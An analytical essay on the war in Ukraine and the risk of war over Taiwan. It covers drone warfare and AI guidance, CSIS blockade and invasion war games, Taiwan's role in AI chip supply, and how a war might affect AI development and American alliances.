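The front has moved very little in two years. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank that maps the fighting, found that Russia took or consolidated 196 square kilometres in November, but that its net gain was under 20 after subtracting what Ukraine recovered (Saillofest, 2026, *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*). From March to November, Russia lost about 300 square kilometres overall. Black Bird Group, another team of analysts, estimates that Russia lost 88 square kilometres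 in November (Костенко, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). The two estimates differ on who gained ground that month, but the gap is less than 0.02 per cent of Ukraine's territory.

Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) compares this estimate with ISW's figure for Russia's net territorial gain. Together, the two figures imply more than 3,400 Russian casualties per square kilometre of net gain. Armies tend to overestimate enemy losses, but even half that number would be extraordinarily high.

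The Institute for the Study of War said after October that Russian forces had "lost the initiative" in much of the theatre (Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). The newsletter Jomini of the West estimated an 80 to 95 per cent chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas, the eastern region it most wants, was exhausted (2026, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*). But Ukraine made no gains in the last week of November, so even if the Russian offensive is exhausted, Ukraine may not be able to win back what it has lost.

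Russia has put more of its effort into bombing. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) describes three daytime strikes in a row as part of an intensifying campaign against Kyiv and other cities. Ukraine has answered with long-range attacks on Moscow and St Petersburg, and in November it destroyed a section of the bridge linking Russia to Crimea.

American envoys brought Russia and Ukraine together in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. The two sides agreed in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners each, but did not agree on how to end the war. Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026) write in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* that Russia demanded four whole regions, including land it has failed to capture, and wanted Ukraine to renounce NATO and demilitarize. They think the Kremlin is using the talks to divide Ukraine's supporters. Culverwell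 (2026) reported in *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says* that Zelensky has offered a ceasefire along the present front, which he called a "very big compromise".

American, European and Ukrainian officials met online on 4 December to prepare for another round of talks, but nobody had set a date for it (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). American officials seem divided. The envoy Jared Kushner spoke of very positive progress on security guarantees, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told NATO diplomats that Russia was not serious (Hyatt, 2026, *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*). CIA director John Ratcliffe called the war "virtually a strategic stalemate" and expected Putin to consider diplomacy only if Russia's winter campaign failed (Culverwell, 2026, *Putin could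 turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*).

A ceasefire would leave Ukraine with a commitment problem. Russia could use the pause to rebuild its army and attack again, and few Ukrainians would trust its promise not to after it violated the Budapest Memorandum. Demilitarizing, as Russia demands, would make the problem worse by leaving Ukraine weaker after the deal than before it. Ukraine therefore wants guarantees from countries that would fight to defend it or, failing that, an army strong enough to make another invasion hopeless.

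#### Did American power fail?

American power did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, and a peace on the present lines would leave Russia holding land it took by force. Few governments recognize the annexations, but withholding recognition does little to protect the people who live there. The assumption that nobody changes European borders by force no longer holds in practice.

Western aid has also helped a much smaller country hold off Russia for almost five years. The fighting since 2025 complicates both readings. Russia failed to break through after most American donations stopped, so Ukraine and Europe could do more without them than many people expected. But they still relied partly on American weapons and intelligence, so the war doesn't show how Ukraine would manage with no American help. It also doesn't show what Washington would do for a NATO member, because its promise to NATO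 members is much stronger and Russia has not yet tested it with an invasion.

### How a drone finds and hits its target

The first-person-view (FPV) drone has changed the front more than any other weapon. It is a small craft with four propellers that its pilot flies into the target. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes how his Ukrainian team used these drones during his six months as a volunteer.

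1. A separate reconnaissance drone spots a target, and headquarters asks the team to attack it.
2. The pilot launches the drone, which carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. It has no satellite navigation, so a navigator watching other video feeds tells the pilot where to go.
3. The pilot steers by radio from up to 10 kilometres away, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.
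4. The pilot identifies the target and dives. Hills and buildings often block the signal near the ground, so the drone may cover the last few metres on momentum alone.

In good conditions, the whole process took Jajcay's team about 15 minutes.

A jammer stops the drone by broadcasting noise on the frequency that carries the pilot's commands. It has the advantage of being close. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 250 metres away, the jammer's signal at the drone is

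(10,000 / 250)² = 1,600

times as strong. Russian troops use portable jammers that protect an area 200 to 300 metres across in each direction, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the researcher Kateryna Bondar for a Washington think tank.

AI guidance removes the need for a signal in that last stretch. The pilot finds the target as before, then flips a switch while the drone is still outside the jammer's range. A small onboard computer tracks the target from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it. In combat, these systems recognize targets from about a kilometre away on average. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses the last 250 metres in 15 seconds, and the jammer can no longer stop it by blocking the pilot's signal.

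This modest kind of AI uses small image-recognition models on cheap chips. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a complete module for $50 to $100. The software can usually hit a tank but can't reliably pick out the tank's weakest point. People still choose what to attack, and УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported in September 2026 that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

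### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

CSIS reports that guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. CSIS also describes the gain as three- to fourfold, but the ranges above imply a gain of between 3.5 and 8 times.

Jajcay counted his team's results and found that 43 per cent of flights hit the target. The rate fell to 20–30 per cent if he included requests the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the flights. Suppose guidance had saved all of those drones, and they had then hit as often as the rest. The hit rate would have been

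43 / (100 − 31) ≈ 62 per cent,

which is about one and a half times as high.

The average cost of a hit is the price of a flight divided by the hit rate. The table uses Jajcay's figure of about $500 a flight, adds $100 for guidance, and takes the midpoint of each CSIS range.

| Source of the hit rate | Guidance | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS interviews | None | 15% | $3,330 |
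| CSIS interviews | AI | 75% | $800 |
| Jajcay's count | None | 43% | $1,160 |
| Jajcay's count, if guidance defeated all enemy jamming | AI | 62% | $970 |

Guidance cuts the cost by three quarters on the first set of figures and by only a sixth on the second. The saving for most units is probably somewhere in between. Jajcay's team mostly attacked targets that another weapon had already hit, which are easier to hit than a moving truck. Guidance also corrects pilot errors, but it can't prevent dud warheads or flat batteries. Even so, a $100 module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by a fifth, for example from 43 to 52 per cent.

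Mortars can be cheaper to use than even cheap drones. Jajcay pointed out that a mortar shell costs less than $100, so a crew could fire at least eight for the price of one hit by a guided drone. He advised NATO armies to buy mortars first. This was reasonable for his sector in early 2025, but it leaves out the value of striking beyond mortar range, which later drones do routinely.

Reducing the demand for personnel may matter more to Ukraine than saving money. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the guided systems in half an hour to a day, while the standard course for FPV pilots took about five weeks.

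### AI or mass production?

Drones were causing most of the casualties before many of them had AI. In mid-2025 Jajcay thought the common claim that they caused 60 to 70 per cent was broadly accurate. ISW (2025) described both armies as having trouble with machine vision at about that time. It also cited a figure from one medical facility near the town of Pokrovsk, where FPV drone attacks along roads caused 70 per cent of injuries to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. That figure is consistent with drones causing most casualties, but one hospital near a heavily attacked road can't represent the whole front.

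CSIS reports that Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and bought only 10,000 with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent. So mass production and human pilots had made drones the main cause of battlefield deaths before AI could have contributed much.

Guidance has become much more common since then. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's early 2025 estimate that Ukraine wanted it on at least half the drones it bought that year, and predicted a twelve-fold gain in killing power. If half the drones became three or four times as accurate and the total stayed the same, there would be only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits, so a twelve-fold gain would also require far more drones.

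By July 2026, the military journalist Axe thought AI had largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay (*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, 2026). He considered larger fixed-wing drones more important, which began using AI in 2026 to hit supply trucks up to about 150 miles behind the front. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these drones a year, and millions of FPVs. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reported that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets in June and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 soldiers. These totals presumably come from Ukraine's armed forces, which have an interest in reporting high numbers.

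The timing supports Axe, since Russia's advance stalled in the same months that AI guidance spread, but other things changed too. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block. According to StrategyPage, these made up 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones and 24 per cent of Russia's in April 2026. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* gave more credit to Ukraine's better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery than to drones alone. Soldiers' accounts can't show what stalled the advance, because people generalize from what worked in their sector, as the Australian Army Research Centre has pointed out.

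Mass production and human pilots changed the war first, and AI has made that change harder to reverse by weakening the best defence against it. Ukraine may keep an advantage in AI for a while because it has so much video to train its software on. Forces News put the total at 228 years in 2024. But Russia is not far behind, and cheap weapons help whoever can build the most. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky's claim that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027.

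### Bombers, airports and borders

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones in what it called Operation Spiderweb. Agents had hidden the drones in wooden cabins on trucks, whose unsuspecting drivers parked near the bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The security service said some drones lost their signal and finished the attack with AI guidance.

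Ukraine claimed it hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Even the lower figure is remarkable, because the losses included long-range bombers that Russia no longer makes. The 117 drones would have cost under $600,000 even at $5,000 each, which is probably too high. But the attack took 18 months to plan and would be harder to repeat.

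The bombers could carry nuclear weapons, but Russia could still retaliate after a nuclear attack because its missile submarines and land-based missiles were untouched. The operation is still troubling for the United States, because American bombers also stand in the open on a few bases, and distance from an enemy does little to protect them from drones that arrive by truck.

Drones have also entered NATO airspace. About 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot down a few of them. Many were plywood and foam decoys worth perhaps $10,000 each, while the fighters' missiles cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more each. Poland asked for consultations with its allies but did not ask them to go to war. Later that month, Copenhagen's airport closed for hours because of drones that nobody has publicly traced to an owner.

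Such incidents have become almost routine. Polish airports suspended flights on three consecutive days in September 2026 during Russian attacks on Ukraine, according to УНН, and Romania scrambled fighters in early December after a drone appeared near a port. NATO's promise still covers an invasion, which is what it was written for. But no ally would start a war over a foam drone in a field, so Russia can test air defences and frighten voters at little risk.

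### What carries over to the sea

Ukraine has almost no large warships, yet it has driven Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. Two missiles fired from the coast sank the flagship *Moskva* in April 2022. Remote-controlled explosive boats costing roughly $250,000 each later sank several smaller ships. Russia moved most of its fleet from Crimea to ports farther east, and Ukraine could export grain by sea again.

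Numbers help the attacker at sea as they do on land. If a ship's defences stop 90 per cent of the boats that attack it, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 per cent.

Those 20 boats would cost about $5 million, while a large modern warship costs several hundred million dollars or more. To land troops, a navy has to bring its ships close to shore, where such attacks are easiest. Ships in harbour and aircraft on the ground are also exposed to the kind of surprise attack that succeeded in Operation Spiderweb.

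The FPV drone itself is poorly suited to war at sea. It flies about 10 kilometres with a charge too small to sink a warship, so a naval drone needs more range, a bigger warhead and a way to find a moving ship over the horizon, all of which raise its price. Ships also have more electrical power for jamming than a soldier with a portable set, which makes on-board guidance more valuable, but CSIS found that this guidance had not yet been adapted to boats.

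Keeping enemy ships away isn't enough to keep a port open, because the port can still be attacked from the air. Russia heavily attacked Ukrainian ports from the air throughout 2026, long after its fleet had withdrawn. Ukraine could still bring in weapons by road and rail from Poland, but the defenders of an island would have to stockpile drones, fuel and spare parts before the fighting began.

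## Why Taiwan matters to both American power and AI

Like Ukraine, Taiwan has no treaty that commits the United States to fight for it. The island has 23 million people and lies about 130 kilometres from China. Its factories make nearly all the advanced AI chips that American companies use. A Chinese attack could cut off the supply of those chips and would force an American president to choose between fighting a nuclear power and letting it take over a friendly democracy.

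### Strategic ambiguity and the summits of 2026

The losing side in the Chinese civil war retreated to Taiwan in 1949, and Chinese leaders have vowed ever since to take the island, by force if necessary. Taiwan is now a self-governing democracy, but it has never formally declared independence, a step Beijing has said could lead to war.

When the United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, it gave up its defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits Washington to supplying weapons but leaves open whether American forces would fight. Supporters of this policy, known as strategic ambiguity, think it deters China from attacking and Taiwan from provoking a war, since neither can be sure what the United States would do.

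Recent presidents have made the policy less steady. Joe Biden said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan, while Donald Trump has been noncommittal. ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) reports that polls over the past five years have found Taiwanese people about evenly split on whether the United States would send soldiers.

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could bring the two countries into conflict. In September he urged Trump to "oppose" Taiwanese independence, a stronger position than the Biden administration's, which was that it did "not support" independence. *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) quotes Jennifer Welch, who worked on Taiwan policy at the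 White House under Trump and Biden. She expected China to use any such change of wording to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support.

Trump did not publicly agree to the change. Taiwan's envoy in Washington pointed out that neither government mentioned Taiwan in its list of the September summit's achievements, according to IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026). In November, Xi told Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence", ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports.

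The clearest sign of a shift is that Trump has held back a $14 billion package of missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defences for Taiwan, which Congress approved in January, and called it a "negotiating chip". In 1982 Ronald Reagan assured Taiwan that the United States had not agreed to consult China about arms sales, so bargaining with China over them is a change even if this sale goes through.

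An earlier $11 billion arms package is going ahead, and in October Taiwan received the first of its long-delayed F-16V fighters. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence scholar, told the Associated Press that the delays are mostly because American factories can't build missiles fast enough for both Taiwan and the war with Iran. Slow production explains the backlog of older orders, worth almost $30 billion, but the $14 billion package is delayed because it hasn't been signed.

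### From a chip design to an AI server

Nvidia designs AI chips in California but owns no factories to make them. It sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC builds the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. For the finest patterns, it uses extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

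The finished processor needs a constant supply of data, so TSMC or a partner mounts it next to stacks of fast memory, mostly from South Korea, on a base with very dense wiring. This step is called advanced packaging. Other companies, many of them Taiwanese, then build the packaged chips into servers with power supplies, cooling and network connections.

American companies can't escape this dependence by switching from one chip designer to another. Sherry Hsiao reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. AMD's rival Helios system uses Taiwanese packaging companies and server makers, and OpenAI went to TSMC for its first in-house AI chip.

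Estimates of Taiwan's market share depend on which chips are counted. TSMC earned about 70 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, but that figure includes many ordinary chips. The American chip industry's association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 69 per cent of the capacity for advanced processors in 2022. They expected its share to fall to 47 per cent by 2032 and the American share to rise from zero to 28 per cent. Taiwan's share of AI chips is higher, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones outside China, and Epoch AI found that nearly all of them are packaged in Taiwan.

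#### How far Arizona has come

TSMC's first plant in Arizona began mass production in late 2024 and produced its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that these wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that Feith dismissed rumours that the United States would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months and expected the country to remain "immensely reliant" on the island for many years.

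TSMC plans to spend about $250 billion on ten American plants, according to *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026). By September, Taiwan's economics ministry had approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investments (Focus Taiwan, 2026), or about 18 per cent of the planned total. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts the plants will make a meaningful difference in time, because of shortages of labour and water.

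Taiwan also has reasons to keep some chip production at home. Its officials said in late 2025 that TSMC's foreign plants must stay two generations behind its best technology in Taiwan. Under that rule, the Arizona plants could still make many useful AI chips by 2029, but not the newest ones. The Arizona plants would help much less in a war if the packaging plants weren't ready too.

### Quarantine, blockade or invasion

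China could put pressure on Taiwan without landing any troops. In a quarantine, its coast guard would stop and inspect ships and call this law enforcement, whereas a blockade is an act of war under international law. Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the American Pacific Fleet, said in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that China might choose to call its operation a quarantine because it claims Taiwan as its own territory. It could then present even a very military operation as a domestic matter, for instance by accusing Taiwanese companies of breaking Chinese rules on chip exports.

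The label could matter a great deal, because the United States would have to decide whether to use force against coast guard ships. At the same event, Jennifer Kavanagh, a military analyst at Defense Priorities, doubted that many countries would join a coalition against a blockade. For most of them, a blockade would mean sending ships on a longer route, which is inconvenient but hardly a threat to their survival.

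#### The blockade games

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports on 26 war games that CSIS ran about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 2028. In the scenario, China declares a zone around Taiwan and orders every ship entering it to stop at a Chinese port for inspection. The designers gave each side four levels of force.

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia board ships without firing | Taiwan uses force only close to its own coast |
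| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces that stop ships anywhere in the zone |
| 3 | The navy and air force openly attack merchant ships and their escorts | American forces join the fighting inside the zone |
| 4 | China attacks Taiwan itself, American forces and possibly Japan | American forces attack outside the zone, including on the Chinese mainland |

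In 21 games the designers fixed both sides' escalation levels, and in the other five the players could escalate or back down. For each week of the blockade, up to 20 weeks, the model calculated how many ships were available, how many reached Taiwan and how much electricity the island could generate.

Taiwan could defeat the coast guard and militia by itself, but it could not cope with submarines and mines, which destroyed 40 per cent of the ships heading for the island even when the United States sent ammunition. At that rate, a ship would have a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) of surviving three trips.

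Energy was a serious problem, but food wasn't. Natural gas ran out in about 10 days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. If no ships got through, electricity production fell to about a fifth of normal once the coal was gone, enough only for emergency services. TSMC uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so a blockade could stop chip production without damaging any factories.

When American forces escorted convoys, they usually kept Taiwan supplied, but often with heavy losses. In one game, electricity fell to 35 per cent of its peacetime level before recovering, and the defenders lost more than a hundred merchant ships. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) describes a worse game, in which the United States and Taiwan lost 153 merchant ships and 33 warships, including two aircraft carriers, and Taiwan could still meet only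 24 per cent of its demand for electricity. Results were much better when Taiwan had protected its power grid and had more merchant ships available.

Two of the five open-ended games turned into general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Five games are far too few to estimate a probability, but they are evidence against the idea that a blockade would let China test American resolve with little loss or risk.

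#### The invasion games

For *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran 24 war games simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They based many of the rules on past operations. For example, they estimated how many troops China could land by studying the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands.

Every game began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force. Chinese ships then surrounded the island, and tens of thousands of soldiers crossed the strait. In the scenario the designers thought most likely, the invaders got ashore but struggled to build up supplies, while American submarines and aircraft sank the ships supporting them. Taiwan stayed independent of Beijing in most of the games, but China won when the designers had Taiwan fight alone.

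Responsible Statecraft (2023) reported that in the most likely scenario, the United States lost about 270 aircraft and 17 ships, and China lost 155 aircraft and 138 ships. Nine in ten of the lost aircraft were on the ground when missiles hit them. In three weeks, American forces suffered about half as many casualties as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In the war games, defending Taiwan successfully depended on four conditions. Taiwan's army had to hold out, American forces had to join the fighting quickly, Japan had to let them fight from its bases, and the Americans needed enough long-range missiles to sink the Chinese fleet. If each condition independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). They aren't really independent, though, because quick American action would make Japan more likely to help. The designers chose the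 conditions for each game, so the share of games that China lost isn't the probability that it would lose a war.

The condition about missiles looks less likely to be met than it did in 2023. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* estimates that some important missiles take three to four years to produce, and the war with Iran has used up part of the stock. Better AI could help American forces find targets, but they would still need enough missiles to hit them.

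Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick ran an invasion game for a committee of the House of Representatives. China landed more than 30,000 troops in three days but took considerable losses. Most American forces survived because they had spread out and their bases were well defended. The players covered only the first six days of the war, so the game can't show who would have won. In the game, China also banned exports to the United States of older types of chip and of materials used in explosives, which illustrates how the chip trade gives both countries ways to hurt each other.

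Neither set of CSIS games included nuclear weapons. In 2024 researchers from CSIS and MIT ran 15 games that did, and found that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when a Chinese invasion was failing. In a real war, a successful defence like those in the earlier games could therefore lead to the most dangerous moment.

### The cost to the world economy

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce world output by about 10 per cent in its first year, more than the pandemic or the 2008 financial crisis did, and that a blockade would reduce it by 5 per cent. World output is forecast to be $128 trillion in 2026, so losses of that size would be about $12.8 trillion and $6.4 trillion. Bloomberg expected a war to cut output by 40 per cent in Taiwan, 17 per cent in China and 7 per cent in the United States.

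The research firm Rhodium Group made a much lower estimate in 2022, of more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk from a blockade. Rhodium treated that as a minimum and left out many knock-on effects, such as sanctions. Both estimates depend mostly on how long the chip supply is cut off and whether the United States and China keep trading, which nobody can know in advance. They also predate the largest AI investments, so they probably understate what the United States would lose.

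### Do chips protect Taiwan?

Many people in Taiwan believe the island's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield". They think China won't attack because it needs the chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan for the same reason.

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) says this argument misidentifies what deters an invasion. If TSMC could make chips using only Taiwanese supplies, its factories would give China a reason to invade, because China could seize them and keep them running. But TSMC relies on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, so an invader who captured the factories would soon lose the supplies and repairs they need. The paper therefore credits the whole international supply chain with the deterrent effect, and contrasts it with oil fields and farmland, which a conqueror can use.

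They make a good case that China couldn't profit by seizing TSMC, but that deters China only if it wants profit. Hsiao argues that Beijing's interest in Taiwan is much older than the AI boom and doesn't depend on economic benefit. Xi has tied his legacy to bringing the island under Communist Party rule. Chinese regulators have considered stopping Chinese companies from using foreign foundries for their advanced chips, which would make little sense if Beijing expected to take over TSMC.

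Hsiao concludes that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for the United States than for China. Her evidence supports this, but it doesn't follow that Taiwan now matters more to the United States than to China. Many Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as unfinished business from a civil war, and they might accept enormous losses to settle it.

The shield may also be weakening on the Chinese side. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. American export controls have already cut China off from most advanced foreign AI chips, so China has less access to lose. A war would also damage the American AI industry, which some Chinese leaders might see as a benefit.

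Goldstein argues that protecting chip factories can't justify a war with a nuclear-armed China, and he thinks TSMC's American investments may come to look like a large bribe for military protection. He is right that chips are a poor reason to fight, if only because the fighting would probably stop production. A president who values the chips highly before a war may therefore find, once it begins, that sending troops won't save them. If Chinese leaders understand this, American dependence on Taiwan's chips does little to convince them that the United States would fight for the island.

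Chips still give Washington strong reasons to prevent a war. It could pay for more missiles, help Taiwan store fuel, or protect the island's power grid. These measures would also be useful if Washington cared mainly about Taiwan's democracy or Japan's safety.

### Would AI make either side hurry?

China would have the strongest reason to act soon if its leaders believed that AI was about to give the United States a lasting military advantage. The bargaining model of preventive war predicts that a declining state may attack before such a shift. Cutting off Taiwan's chips would be one way to slow the shift, and it might work better than bombing data centres, since most American companies depend on the same few factories.

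The new chip plants in Arizona give anyone who wants to damage American AI by attacking Taiwan a reason to act before the plants are ready. Losing Taiwan in 2026 would stop most of the growth in American computing power, but the damage would be smaller if half of the chips came from elsewhere by the early 2030s. American missile stocks may also have recovered by then.

China also has good reasons to wait. Its chip industry is improving and its armed forces are growing faster than America's. If it expects to catch up in AI anyway, it has little reason to gamble on a war. American support for Taiwan could also weaken in the meantime, since the United States would have less reason to risk its carriers if it made its own chips. The stalled arms package may encourage Beijing to think it can get part of what it wants through negotiation.

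Moving chip factories to the United States could make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more or less likely. It reduces the damage China could do to American AI, which makes an attack less useful and Washington harder to blackmail, but it may also make Washington less willing to fight for Taiwan. The new plants should reduce the danger if China's motive is to hold back American AI, but they could increase it if the motive is to control Taiwan, unless the United States shows in other ways that it would still help.

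The United States has much less reason to hurry, because it wants to keep the present arrangement. Its danger is that it might grow complacent, expecting AI to solve its military problems in a few years, and put off buying the missiles and merchant ships it would need before then.

### What a war would do to AI development

AI computing power grows through the addition of new chips, so losing Taiwan's production would slow that growth almost immediately. Suppose American computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace for the world, and that factories outside Taiwan kept producing at the same rate but could not expand.

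| Share of new chips that depends on Taiwan | Computing power after one year, as a share of what it would have been | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46% | 21% |
| 50% | 70% | 40% |

Existing chips would still work, so companies could keep running their models and improve them with better methods. But they would have to choose between serving customers and training new systems, and the government would probably claim some of the chips for the war.

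Nobody knows how long the shortage would last. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that the world's output of processors would stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The second estimate seems too pessimistic for AI chips, because Samsung and Intel already have advanced factories and governments would spend enormous sums to expand them. But 20 months would be fast, given how long it has taken to build plants in Arizona.

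#### Which country would lose more?

The United States would lose more chips, because it buys far more of them. But it already has about nine times China's computing power, which it would keep. China would lose its legal and smuggled imports of American-designed chips, most of which also come from TSMC. The LessWrong post therefore suggests that the United States might keep much of its lead.

How long the United States could stay ahead depends on China's own factories. If the United States started with nine units of computing power and China with one, and the loss of Taiwan cut off 90 per cent of new American chips, the United States would add about 1.35 units a year, based on the growth rate in the table. China would overtake it in the fourth year if Chinese factories could double China's computing power every year, or in the eighth if they could increase it by only 50 per cent a year.

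A short war would therefore leave the American lead largely intact, while a long shortage would favour whichever country could build factories faster. These figures assume that both countries' factories survive, but the LessWrong post raises the possibility that the United States might bomb Chinese chip plants and China might launch cyberattacks on American ones.

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, another LessWrong post, imagines a worse outcome for the United States. A war over Taiwan joins those over Ukraine and Iran, economic warfare ends the American AI boom, and China leads the world in AI by 2030. The post doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is. One commenter points out that if the United States lost its supply of chips from Taiwan, it and China might end up with similar amounts of computing power. Neither would then have enough of a lead to take the time to check its systems more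 carefully.

#### Secrecy and safety

War would also change who controlled AI development. Governments would want the best models for planning, intelligence and cyberattacks, and they would treat details of those models as military secrets, so outside researchers would have less chance to test them. The LessWrong post on timelines predicts secret government projects, attacks on data centres and little opportunity for safety research if leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war.

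Joint work on AI safety between the United States and China would probably end before any fighting over Taiwan began. The two governments launched an official dialogue on AI at their September summit, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), but China has suspended other talks because of Taiwan before. It suspended military and climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island, and arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

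A shortage of chips could still delay dangerous systems, which some people who fear superintelligence might welcome. But the delay would come during a war, when the two governments trusted each other least and had the strongest reasons to deploy whatever systems they had.

### What would happen to American alliances?

If China took Taiwan and the United States did not intervene, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines would have to decide how far they could rely on American promises to defend them. They might rearm, seek nuclear weapons or give way to China in some disputes. Japan has the most to fear, because its westernmost island is about 110 kilometres from Taiwan.

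There are reasons to think that staying out of a war over Taiwan would do limited damage to American credibility. Unlike Japan, Taiwan no longer has a defense treaty with the United States, so staying out would break no formal commitment, even though Biden said that American forces would fight. The political scientist Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that governments judge a threat mainly by the power and interests behind it at the time, and pay little attention to whether a country kept its word elsewhere. America's Asian allies kept their alliances after South Vietnam fell in 1975 and after Washington ended its treaty with Taiwan.

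Those examples are less reassuring than they seem, because an alliance can formally survive while its members prepare to manage without it. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay, and Taiwan had one until the United States forced it to stop in 1988. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo also found in 2015 that countries that had backed down in past disputes were more likely to face new challenges, which counts against Press's argument.

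The loss of Taiwan could also hurt allies militarily, apart from any damage to America's reputation. Brendan Green and Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2022 that China could use the island as a base for submarines and underwater sensors, which would help it find and attack American ships in the Philippine Sea. That could make Japan harder to defend even if it trusted Washington as much as ever.

Fighting and losing would probably be worse for the alliances than staying out. The United States would lose the ships and aircraft that protect its other allies, and its reputation for being able to win. Even a victory could weaken the country. Cancian and colleagues concluded that the losses in their war games would damage America's position in the world for many years. A president could decide that the best way to protect Japan was to stay out and preserve the fleet, but this might not reassure the Japanese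 government.

### How likely is an attack?

American officials have focused on 2027, the year by which Xi reportedly told his armed forces to be ready for a war over Taiwan. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China expected to be able to fight and win such a war by the end of 2027. In March 2026 American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for taking the island. Both can be true, because an army can be ready for a war that its government has no plan to start. Swift thought that 2027 got too much attention, since a crisis could come at any time.

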